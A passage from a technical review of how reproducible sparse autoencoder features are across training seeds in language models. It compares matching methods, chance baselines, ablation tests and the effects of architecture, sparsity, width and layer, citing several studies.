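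An average can also hide how the agreement is distributed. PW-MCC is 0.8 if every pair has a cosine of 0.8, and also if three quarters of the pairs are identical and the rest have a cosine of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.7, 100% of the features count as shared in the first case and 75% in the second.

In real dictionaries, many-to-one and one-to-one matching mostly agree. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of features matched under the two rules had an overlap of 0.978 (intersection size divided by union size). In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), requiring one-to-one matches changed the share of top-50 features common to GPT-2 SAEs by at most 0.2 percentage points. The toy example exaggerates the problem because features are more crowded in two dimensions. With hundreds of dimensions, two features rarely have the same best match.

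Many-to-one matching also takes much less computation, since it only needs the largest entry in each row. The running time of the Hungarian algorithm grows with the cube of the width. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to compare two dictionaries of 65,536 features.

The threshold probably deserves more attention than the choice of matching method. A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two features the same, because it corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, at which one vector accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length.

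### Requiring the encoder to agree

Paulo and Belrose match features between dictionaries by running the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors. They count a feature as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

Suppose A's encoder vectors point in the same directions as its decoder vectors, while B's encoder vectors point at 10, 95 and 60 degrees. The encoder matching pairs A's second feature with B's third, and A's third with B's second. The decoder matching paired second with second and third with third. Only the first feature has the same partner in both matchings, so they share 1 of 3 pairs.

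By this rule, two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their features. Pairs on which the two matchings agreed had an average cosine of 0.72, against 0.33 for the other pairs. Paulo and Belrose describe two clear groups, hits and misses. But the 0.72 average is very close to the threshold, so setting the threshold at 0.6 or 0.8 might change the count a good deal.

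They then trained seven more SAEs and found that about 35% of one SAE's features had no partner in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted better than one that falls to zero. Some features may therefore have no partner however many SAEs one trains.

The measured agreement also depends on which features are included. Dead features count towards the width and can lower the shared fraction. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* excludes features whose encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less.

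### When low agreement is not failure

Song and colleagues tested PW-MCC on synthetic data whose true features they knew. When the SAEs had as many features as the data, PW-MCC followed the same trend during training as the score against the true dictionary, and the two ended at similar values. This supports using PW-MCC when the true features are unknown.

With 160 SAE features for 80 true ones, the SAEs scored 0.95 against the true dictionary but only 0.77 against each other. Song and colleagues explain that several learned features can match one true feature well, and SAEs trained from different seeds learn different ones. Part of the gap may also come from the formula, because the score against the true dictionary uses only the best 80 pairs, while PW-MCC averages over all 160 features. With 80 SAE features for 800 true ones, both scores were low, at 0.75 and 0.60.

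A low PW-MCC could mean that an SAE has too many features or too few. For a real SAE, there is no way to tell which, because nobody knows how many concepts a language model represents.

### Counting reappearances over many seeds

A comparison of two SAEs cannot separate a feature that nearly always returns from one that was lucky once. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore estimate a reappearance probability for each feature. They train N + 1 SAEs, choose one as the anchor and compute, for each of its features,

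p̂_i = (number of other SAEs with a decoder vector at cosine 0.7 or more to feature i) / N

A feature is stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 96 SAEs there are 95 comparisons, so a stable feature needs a match in at least 91 of them and an unstable feature has a match in at most 4. In their main experiment the average p̂ was about 0.75, which means that many-to-one matching finds, on average, about 75% of the anchor's features in one other SAE.

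Most studies use far fewer seeds. With three SAEs, each feature has two comparisons, and researchers often call it stable if it passes both. A feature with a true reappearance probability of 0.7 passes both 49% of the time (0.7²) and fails both 9% of the time. About half of such features would therefore be called stable, although hardly any would reach 91 matches out of 95. With nine comparisons, only 4% would pass them all. A few seeds may be enough to estimate the average similarity of two dictionaries, but they are a poor basis for judging a single feature.

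Even with more seeds, each match is compared only with the anchor, so the matches may not resemble one another. Two vectors can each have a cosine of 0.7 with the anchor's vector and still be perpendicular to each other. A feature with a high p̂ may therefore match quite different directions in different seeds.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

In the toy example, a random direction in the plane would match one of A's features about half the time. Such chance matches are rare in high-dimensional spaces, but searching a large dictionary for the best match makes them more likely.

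The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√d. The largest of F such values is roughly √(2 ln F) standard deviations above the mean, which gives

expected best cosine ≈ √(2 ln F / d)

For GPT-2 small, d = 768. A width of 16,384 gives √(19.4/768) = 0.16, and a width of 131,072 gives √(23.6/768) = 0.18. The approximation runs a little high, but an eightfold increase in width barely changes the result. The dimension matters more, and with d = 128 and 1,000 features the result is 0.33. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, found a group of poorly matched features in 128 dimensions with cosines of about 0.25 to 0.4, close to what random directions would give.

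A match at 0.7 is therefore very unlikely to occur by chance in a language model of ordinary size. Averages are easier to misread, because a mean maximum cosine of 0.3 could be chance in one model and real agreement in another. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives a more exact baseline and reports agreement as a multiple of it. The predicted baselines were within 0.03% of the measured ones for dimensions from 128 to 1,024.

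Liu's main experiment used a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. By epoch 20, the SAEs' reconstruction loss had stopped improving, but their decoder vectors agreed no better than random ones. For TopK SAEs, agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73, or 2.44 times chance. On a layer of Pythia 410M, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance at every width tested, given enough training.

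*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports the same pattern when compute is limited and the SAEs train on stored activations. Reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity of the decoder vectors was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. If the baseline were 0.16, the score would be at most about 0.162. Longer training raised decoder agreement, but agreement in activations and effects lagged behind.

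An SAE can also reconstruct its input well when most of its features are wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four SAE architectures recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features in synthetic data, while explaining about 71% of the variance.

The random baseline has to use the same search as the real comparison. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports a mean decoder cosine of 0.724 across seeds and a random value of 0.034. But its random candidates were not chosen for decoder similarity, so 0.034 is roughly the cosine of arbitrary pairs, and the best of 1,280 random directions would score higher.

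Another baseline keeps the SAE training but removes what the language model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable fraction collapsed across a wide range of thresholds, while SAEs on the trained GPT-2 kept a large stable group. The agreement they measured is therefore not just a product of SAE training.

### Do matched features behave alike?

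Two features can have the same decoder direction but activate on different tokens. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, argues that claims about decoder similarity are separate from claims about activation behaviour, and that the usual evaluations confuse the two.

The most direct check is to run both SAEs on held-out text and correlate the coefficients of matched features across tokens. A simpler version ignores the size of the coefficients and compares only which tokens each feature is active on. If one feature is active on 100 tokens, its match on 80, and both on 60, then at least one is active on 120 tokens, and the firing overlap is 60/120 = 0.5. The overlap can be this low even if the two features have identical decoder vectors.

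Matching can also use activation patterns. The clinical paper first pairs features by decoder cosine, then looks among candidates above 0.7 for the one whose activity over time correlates best. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) pairs features of an image model both by decoder vectors and by activity on 50,000 images. For ReLU SAEs, pairing by decoder vectors gave an average decoder cosine of 0.525 and a coefficient correlation of 0.417, while pairing by activity gave 0.496 and 0.416. The compared methods ranked the same under both pairings. The paper calls its coefficient correlation MCC, but Song and colleagues use that abbreviation for a score based on decoder cosines, so the two papers' MCC scores measure different things.

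Correlated activations still do not show that two features have the same effect on the model. An ablation test removes a feature's contribution from the activation vector, runs the remaining layers and records how the output changes. It then does the same for the matched feature and compares the two changes. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ran this test on ReLU SAEs for two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. A pair passed if

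Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

where δ is the change from ablating the first feature and δ′ the change from ablating its match. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs and tested 2,560 one-to-one pairs. The pass rates were 12%, 41% and 70%. When Li shuffled the matches among the same features, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so the test does detect real agreement.

In all three settings, every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but cosines that high did not guarantee a pass. At layer 6 of DINOv2, where only 12% of pairs passed, 208 of the 512 pairs that met this threshold failed. The SAEs at that layer had 552 active features per token, far more than most SAEs for language models, so the exact rates may not carry over.

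Li also gives a formula for the same error at the layer where the SAE sits, before any later layer runs:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' coefficients across all tokens, and r is the size of the second feature's coefficients relative to the first's. The formula shows that the usual threshold is weak. For given c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − c²ρ². Even if two features are active on the same tokens in the same proportions (ρ = 1), a decoder cosine of 0.7 gives an error of at least 0.51. An error of 0.25 or less requires a cosine of at least 0.87. The threshold Li fitted to the test results was stricter still, requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71.

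The layer error predicted the outcome of the full test well, with 23 to 34 wrong predictions among the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for the two cosines alone. Computing the layer error also takes much less compute than running the later layers for every feature. But one pair agreed at the layer (error 0.178) and clearly disagreed at the output (0.451), and it did so again on new images.

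A substitution test replaces one feature with its match from the other dictionary. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) does this in the reconstruction for SAEs from different layers of a language model, then measures the model's loss and the explained variance. The same test would work for two SAEs trained with different seeds.

### What the runs have in common

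Most seed experiments vary the initial weights but not the order of the training data. Paulo and Belrose gave every SAE the same data in the same order, and Gerasimov and colleagues used the same sampling order in all 96 runs. This isolates the effect of the initial weights, but it probably makes the dictionaries more alike than they would be if the data were reshuffled. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) used the seed to vary both the initial weights and the text samples. Its runs are closer to real retraining, but a difference between them could come from either source.

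Pairwise comparisons also share SAEs. Five SAEs give ten pairs, and each SAE is in four of them, so one unusual run affects four of the ten scores. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* treats such scores as dependent. Counting them as ten independent measurements would underestimate the error.

Shared initial weights are a more serious problem. *Gemma Scope* (2024) is a large public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models that many later projects use. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. If this gave SAEs of the same shape identical initial weights, feature 500 at one layer began in the same direction as feature 500 at the next, and some of their similarity after training could come from those shared weights. Paulo and Belrose suspect that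 this helped Balagansky and colleagues match Gemma Scope features across neighbouring layers in an earlier study. Researchers also cannot use the collection to measure how its features would change under a new seed.

### Predicting stability from a single run

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know from one run which features are likely to reappear in others. Lim, Dasari and colleagues tried to predict this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia 70M, using three seeds and up to a billion tokens. A feature counted as stable if it had a match at 0.7 in both other SAEs and as unstable if it had a match in neither. They left out features with a match in only one, and those active on fewer than 100 of the 1.3 million test tokens.

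They then fitted a logistic regression to six statistics that need only one SAE. The score is AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5. The results for k = 64 were:

| Statistic | Meaning | AUROC alone | Loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor crowding | mean cosine with the ten nearest decoder vectors in the same dictionary | 0.816 | 0.032 |
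| Reconstruction contribution | extra error from removing the feature where it is active | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean activation | average coefficient where it is active | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Encoder norm | length of the encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Activation frequency | share of tokens on which it is active | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | constant added to its encoder score | 0.545 | 0.004 |

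All six together reached 0.869. Crowding was the best single predictor, but mean activation contributed slightly more that the other statistics could not replace.

Lim and colleagues found that crowded features returned more often across seeds than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, with every seed finding an isolated direction and a crowded region leaving more freedom in where the features end up. One explanation they offer is that crowded regions represent important concepts that always attract features, while isolated features are more often accidents of the initial weights.

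Lim and colleagues used activations to test whether crowded features pass the threshold only because they have many neighbours in the other dictionary, and a different feature happens to be close enough. The coefficients of stable features and their matches had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match reached at most 0.03. Agreement was highest for the most crowded features, at 0.95, compared with 0.87 for the most isolated. The researchers also rotated the other dictionary at random, which preserves how crowded it is but destroys real correspondence. No pair then reached 0.7, and crowding predicted the closest matches no better than chance.

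These checks make the result fairly convincing, at least for activation behaviour. As Lim and colleagues acknowledge, they do not show that matched features have the same effect on the model. The labels are also noisy because they rest on only two comparisons per feature, as the 49% figure above suggests. When Lim and colleagues trained five SAEs and used four comparisons, crowding predicted stability better (0.857, up from 0.812), so noise in the labels probably hid some of the effect.

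The classifier worked on larger Pythia models almost as well as classifiers fitted to those models. On GPT-2 small it scored 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier fitted to that model, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's means and spreads. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, worse than guessing. The classifier also has to be fitted at a similar stage of training. One fitted after 50 million tokens scored only 0.697 at a billion tokens. Lim and colleagues tested only TopK SAEs, all trained on data in the same order, so whether the classifier works for other architectures is an open question.

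Stability depended heavily on k. At a billion tokens, 64% of all features were stable with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and 3.4% with k = 256. Dead features explain part of the drop, since they made up 69% of the dictionary at k = 256, but only about 16% of the live features were stable. When Lim and colleagues recalibrated the threshold against chance for each k, still only 13% to 15% of features matched at k = 256, compared with 66% to 84% at the two smaller values.

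## Which architecture gives the most reproducible features?

No architecture gives the most reproducible features in every study. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agree across seeds more than TopK SAEs do, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Song and colleagues instead found the most agreement with TopK and the least with ReLU. The results probably differ more because of how each group trained its SAEs than because of the activation rules, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

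### Two studies that favour ReLU

Paulo and Belrose compared architectures on GPT-2 and found that ReLU and gated SAEs both overlapped more between seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. They plot this comparison without stating percentages, so it supports an order but gives little information about the size of the gaps. The result fits with earlier work they cite, in which ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their features between seeds, though those SAEs had fewer features. Paulo and Belrose's best-known figures, 42% shared features on Pythia 160M and 30% on Llama 3.1 8B (where the SAEs had 131,000 features), are for TopK SAEs only.

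The comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues is more useful because it reports L0 and explained variance alongside stability. All of its SAEs have 16,384 features and use layer 7 of GPT-2. HierarchicalTopK is a TopK variant that trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k at once.

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
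| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

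At an L0 of about 60, ReLU gives by far the most reproducible features, followed by HierarchicalTopK, JumpReLU, and then TopK and BatchTopK, which are nearly tied. Gerasimov and colleagues infer from the tie that the hard limit on active features causes most of the seed dependence, and that it hardly matters whether the limit applies to each token or to a whole batch.

ReLU also reconstructs much worse at this L0. It leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. One might then suspect that ReLU is only stable because it attempts less. The table has three pairs with nearly equal explained variance, which allow a fairer comparison:

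| Explained variance | More stable SAE | Less stable SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.856 and 0.862 | ReLU, L0 91: 76.4% stable, 0.6% unstable | TopK, L0 32: 61.9% stable, 5.3% unstable |
| 0.884 and 0.882 | JumpReLU, L0 58: 62.0% stable, 3.4% unstable | TopK, L0 48: 56.0% stable, 8.0% unstable |
| 0.902 and 0.902 | JumpReLU, L0 93: 60.2% stable, 3.8% unstable | TopK, L0 80: 49.9% stable, 11.8% unstable |

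ReLU still leads on reproducibility, but it needs almost three times as many active features per token to match TopK's reconstruction, so anyone explaining a token would have that many more features to read. The table has no ReLU SAE with an explained variance above 0.856, so it cannot show whether ReLU would still lead at the levels TopK reaches.

JumpReLU's advantage over TopK depends on L0. At an L0 of about 30, the two have almost the same fraction of stable features. As L0 rises to 80 or 90, that fraction falls by 12 percentage points for TopK but only 2 for JumpReLU. HierarchicalTopK also has more stable features than TopK at equal reconstruction. At an explained variance of 0.876, 72% of its features are stable, compared with about 58% for TopK, estimated by linear interpolation between the results at k = 32 and k = 48.

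Small gaps in this table deserve some caution. In a separate comparison of layers, Gerasimov and colleagues report 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable features for what appears to be the same TopK configuration, instead of 52.2% and 9.8%. A different number of seeds might explain this, since it changes how many matches a feature needs to count as stable. The 7.5-point shift in stable features is larger than the 6-point gap between JumpReLU and TopK in the middle row above, but only about half the gap between ReLU and TopK.

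It is also unclear whether the JumpReLU SAEs in this comparison were trained with the original JumpReLU loss, which penalises the number of active features. Gerasimov and colleagues say that theirs include an L1-style penalty, which they think may partly explain the improved stability. If the penalties do differ, the result may not carry over to SAEs trained with the original loss.

### One study that favours TopK

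Song and colleagues trained seven kinds of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia 160M, with 16,384 features, and on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens. For each kind, they tried six sparsity settings and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, the average cosine similarity between features under the best one-to-one pairing. The setting they kept is in brackets, where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty.

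| SAE | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 (k = 20) | 0.79 (k = 80) |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 (k = 20) | 0.74 (k = 80) |
| Gated | 0.74 (λ = 0.06) | 0.70 (λ = 0.04) |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 (k = 20) | 0.58 (k = 80) |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 (λ = 0.025) | 0.57 (λ = 0.025) |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 (L0 = 40) | 0.74 (L0 = 40) |
| ReLU | 0.47 (λ = 0.06) | 0.57 (λ = 0.03) |

A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the activation vector from the first few features alone, then from a larger group, and so on up to the full dictionary. P-Anneal is a ReLU variant that changes the shape of its sparsity penalty during training.

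TopK gives the most reproducible features on both models, and gated SAEs are never far behind BatchTopK. JumpReLU ranks sixth on Pythia but ties for second on Gemma. The Pythia scores are averages over three seeds, while the Gemma scores use two, so each architecture's Gemma score comes from a single pair of dictionaries.

### Why do the rankings conflict?

Gerasimov and colleagues count features above a cosine threshold, while Song and colleagues average the cosines. These scores can rank two dictionaries differently, but that is unlikely to be the main reason their results differ. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold, ReLU always came first, JumpReLU stayed in the middle, and TopK and BatchTopK remained nearly identical. The average cosine is the area under the curve of the share of features above each threshold, so an architecture that leads at every threshold should also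 lead on the average.

The published numbers also put a floor under the average. For the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 62, 81.0% of features had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and another 18.7% had one in more than 5%. The share of features with a match in one other SAE is therefore, on average, at least

0.810 × 0.95 + 0.187 × 0.05 = 0.78

Each of those matches has a cosine of 0.7 or more, so the mean best cosine is at least 0.54 (0.78 × 0.7), even if every other feature scores zero. One-to-one pairing could lower this slightly. Song and colleagues measured 0.47 for ReLU on Pythia, so the two groups' ReLU dictionaries must actually differ in how reproducible they are.

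Dead and rare features are a better explanation. Song and colleagues show that their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had more of both than their TopK and gated SAEs, and that these features lower the average. They do not show that ReLU would overtake TopK without them. If live ReLU features agreed as well as TopK's do (0.82) and dead ones no better than chance (about 0.15), a rough calculation suggests that 52% of the dictionary would have to be dead to lower the average to 0.47 and account for the whole gap.

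The ReLU SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues must have had far fewer dead features. A dead feature that stays near its random starting direction has almost no chance of a match at 0.7, so it would count as unstable, and only 0.3% of their ReLU features were unstable. Their training setup includes an auxiliary loss that revives dead features, which may be part of the reason. This difference in dead features is inferred from the scores, but it would explain why ReLU came first in one study and last in the other.

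Song and colleagues' scores are also harder to compare because they report each architecture's best consistency within the range of settings they tried, whatever the L0. On Pythia, TopK did best at k = 20, the smallest value they tried, and ReLU at λ = 0.06, the largest. Either might have scored higher outside the range. A low k favours TopK, but probably not by enough to reverse the order on GPT-2. Reducing k from 64 to 32 there raised the stable fraction from 52% to 62%, which is still 14 points below the less stable of the two ReLU SAEs.

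In Gerasimov and colleagues' results, ReLU features are more reproducible than TopK features whether the SAEs are matched on L0 or on explained variance. The choice of matching could still matter on Pythia and Gemma. Song and colleagues report no strong trade-off between reconstruction and consistency, and they report that SAEs with similar reconstruction could differ a lot in PW-MCC. This disagrees with the trade-off that Gerasimov and colleagues describe, unless the trade-off depends on the model.

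The choice of model could explain why the comparisons disagree. Both comparisons that favour ReLU used GPT-2, and the one that favours TopK used Pythia and Gemma. The ranking also changed within one group's experiments, where JumpReLU rose from 0.49 to 0.74, but the layer, the width and the number of seeds changed along with the model.

Training length may also contribute. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on a billion tokens, and Song and colleagues trained on half as many. Song's BatchTopK SAEs started with low agreement, overtook the gated ones during training, and were still improving at the end. So the ranking depends on when training stops, but there is no evidence that ReLU would have caught up with TopK.

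Dead and rare features are the best supported of these explanations. Rescoring Song and colleagues' dictionaries without the dead features would take little compute, but training both groups' SAEs on the same model would be a better test.

### What a matched comparison would need

Nobody appears to have compared TopK, JumpReLU and gated SAEs together at equal L0 or equal explained variance. Song and colleagues include all three but match neither quantity. Gerasimov and colleagues leave out gated SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose leave out JumpReLU. Without a matched comparison, the ranking of gated SAEs is especially uncertain, because their features are more reproducible than TopK's on GPT-2 but less reproducible on Pythia and Gemma.

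*Beyond SAEs* similarly argues that results from research on more consistent SAEs are hard to compare because the studies use such different widths, sparsity levels and training procedures. Its experiments use one protocol at fixed L0 levels and include ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but not JumpReLU or gated SAEs.

The paper also tests ReLU and TopK on synthetic activation vectors with 768 entries, built from a known dictionary with about 60 features active at a time. The score is the average cosine between learned and true features:

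| True features | ReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The last TopK score is barely above the roughly 0.16 expected from random directions. Across all methods and settings in these synthetic tests, dictionaries that better recovered the true features also agreed more across seeds (correlation 0.90), so ReLU was probably more reproducible than TopK here.

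Song and colleagues' synthetic test favoured TopK, by 0.97 to 0.63, so synthetic data haven't settled the question either. Their data had far fewer features than the data in *Beyond SAEs*, and the same number were active in every example, as a TopK SAE assumes. In *Beyond SAEs* that number varies, which may be why TopK does worse there, but the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

### How k and width change stability

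Within TopK, a larger k usually means less agreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found this on Pythia 160M. Gerasimov and colleagues found it on GPT-2, where the fraction of unstable features more than doubled between k = 32 and k = 80. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the most extreme case, a near-total loss of stable features at k = 256.

A smaller k is not always better. Song and colleagues tried k = 20 and k = 40 on Gemma 2 2B, but TopK did best at k = 80. Their explanation is based on synthetic data with 40 true features, exactly 8 of them active in each example. Recovery of the true features peaked at k = 8. It fell steeply below that, because the SAE had to merge or leave out some features, and more gently above it, where the SAE had room for near-duplicates. If real activations behave similarly, the best k depends on how many concepts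 the model typically represents at once, which nobody knows. Song and colleagues suggest trying several values and choosing one where agreement is high.

Width has a less regular effect. Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features. Gerasimov and colleagues varied width and layer together, using TopK SAEs on three models. Each table cell gives the fraction of unstable features, then the fraction of stable ones.

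| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% / 33.9% | 16.1% / 35.6% | 8.8% / 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% / 44.7% | 6.6% / 44.0% | 5.1% / 43.2% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% / 48.4% | 3.5% / 47.0% | 4.0% / 43.3% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 13.6% / 42.1% | 10.9% / 55.8% | 4.9% / 63.4% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6.2% / 51.3% | 9.6% / 56.9% | 46.8% / 31.6% |
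| Pythia 160M, layer 10 | 6.4% / 46.1% | 7.7% / 52.7% | 11.4% / 45.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2% / 65.3% | 2.7% / 64.7% | 2.1% / 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% / 56.3% | 1.2% / 54.8% | 2.4% / 48.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% / 68.1% | 0.8% / 62.9% | 2.0% / 50.9% |

The stable fraction fell between the smallest and largest widths in seven of the nine rows, which broadly agrees with Paulo and Belrose. It rose at layer 4 of GPT-2 and Pythia. The unstable fraction often changed independently of the stable fraction. At layer 7 of Gemma, for example, both fractions fell, so more features reappeared in some SAEs but not in others.

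The jump to 46.8% unstable features at layer 7 of Pythia looks like a training problem. A wider SAE has more features to train, and instability would rise if many of them died or were trained on too few examples. This explanation is a guess, but it is a reason not to conclude from this row that wider SAEs are generally less stable.

Paulo and Belrose also suggest that SAEs trained on larger models share fewer features between seeds, with Llama as their main example. But they gave larger models wider SAEs, at a fixed 36 features per dimension. At equal width, Gemma 2 2B has a higher stable fraction than the much smaller GPT-2 in every row of the table. Llama's low figure may therefore be due more to its SAE's 131,000 features than to the model's size.

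### Layers and frequency

On GPT-2, later layers are clearly more stable. With 16,384 features, the unstable fraction drops from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10. This drop is larger than any difference between architectures at layer 7. Gemma shows a similar trend in its unstable features, while Pythia shows no consistent trend. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap was almost constant across Pythia's middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer.

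Feature overlap also depends on which activations the SAE is trained on. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for SAEs trained on the output of a feedforward layer than for those trained on the residual stream, the running sum that passes from layer to layer. They found this on GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small language model, but not on Pythia. Their 42% for Pythia comes from feedforward outputs, whereas the main results of Song and colleagues and of Gerasimov and colleagues come from the residual stream.

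Features that activate often tend to be more reproducible. Song and colleagues grouped the matched features of two TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M by how often they activate:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean cosine | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 0.280 |
| 2.4 to 54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 0.295 |
| 54.1 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 0.209 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 0.157 |
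| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | 0.087 |

The trend is clear on average but is a poor predictor of how reproducible a single feature will be. More than 80% of the features fall in the third and fourth rows, where the means differ by only 0.05 and the standard deviations are three or four times that difference. Lim and colleagues found that frequency alone was a weak predictor on Pythia 70M and no better than guessing on GPT-2. But they excluded features with fewer than about 76 activations per million tokens, which would remove everything in the first two rows, where frequency makes the most difference.

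Paulo and Belrose found a less consistent relationship between frequency and reproducibility. The most frequent features were among those with a partner in all eight other SAEs, and the rarest were among those with none. But many features without a partner were active more often than the typical feature with eight. Frequency therefore helps explain why an architecture with many rare features scores badly, but it doesn't reliably identify reproducible features.

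### Does longer training solve the problem?

Longer training makes features more reproducible, up to a point, in every architecture that these groups followed over time. On Pythia 70M, 15% of the features that Lim and colleagues could label as stable or unstable were stable after 50 million tokens, rising to 76% after a billion. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also examines how reproducibility depends on the amount of data.

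Gerasimov and colleagues tested the longest training runs, with TopK SAEs (k = 64) trained on 10 million to 10 billion tokens of GPT-2 activations. The unstable fraction fell early, then levelled off at about 8%. The stable fraction was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but increasingly slowly. In their other results for this setup, the unstable fraction was 8% to 10% after a billion tokens, so ten times as much training reduced it by at most about two percentage points.

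The plateau is good evidence that unfinished training does not explain all the instability in TopK SAEs, but it was observed at only one layer, one width and one value of k. It is unknown whether JumpReLU or gated SAEs also plateau. Any plateau for ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 would be low, because their unstable fraction was already below 1% after a billion tokens.

### Do different architectures find the same features?

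An architecture can be very reproducible and still find different features from another architecture. Checking this requires matching dictionaries across architectures, such as TopK with JumpReLU. A researcher who trained 73 SAEs on GPT-2 small did this with many-to-one matching of decoder vectors and posted the results on a forum. The table gives the share of matched features for SAEs trained on OpenWebText (web pages) and TinyStories (simple synthetic stories).

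| What differed | OpenWebText | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 55% | 56% |
| TopK and BatchTopK | 54% | 43% |
| TopK and JumpReLU | 57% | 43% |
| JumpReLU and BatchTopK | 60% | 45% |
| k (16, 32 or 64) | 43% to 56% | 33% to 50% |

On web text, changing the architecture altered the dictionary no more than changing the seed did, but on TinyStories it had a somewhat larger effect than the seed. Changing the training text had a much larger effect than either, since SAEs trained on different collections shared only 6% to 29% of their features.

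These numbers probably understate the effect of architecture, because the SAEs of different architectures appear to have shared a seed, which may have inflated their agreement, as with Gemma Scope. The comparison also covers only one small model.

Synthetic data let researchers compare each architecture's features with the same known set. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a more general one does, just as "golden retriever" requires "dog". They trained SAEs with 4,096 features at L0 values from 15 to 45, using five seeds for each, and automatically adjusted the sparsity penalties so that every architecture reached the same L0.

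At an L0 of 20 or 25, JumpReLU and BatchTopK detected the true features almost equally well, and they were close in reconstruction and in the directions they learned. This fits their tie on Gemma and makes it less likely that their activation rules caused the large gap between them on Pythia (0.49 against 0.77). The ranking of the other architectures depended partly on the data. When the strength of each feature varied a lot between examples, ReLU SAEs learned the most accurate directions.

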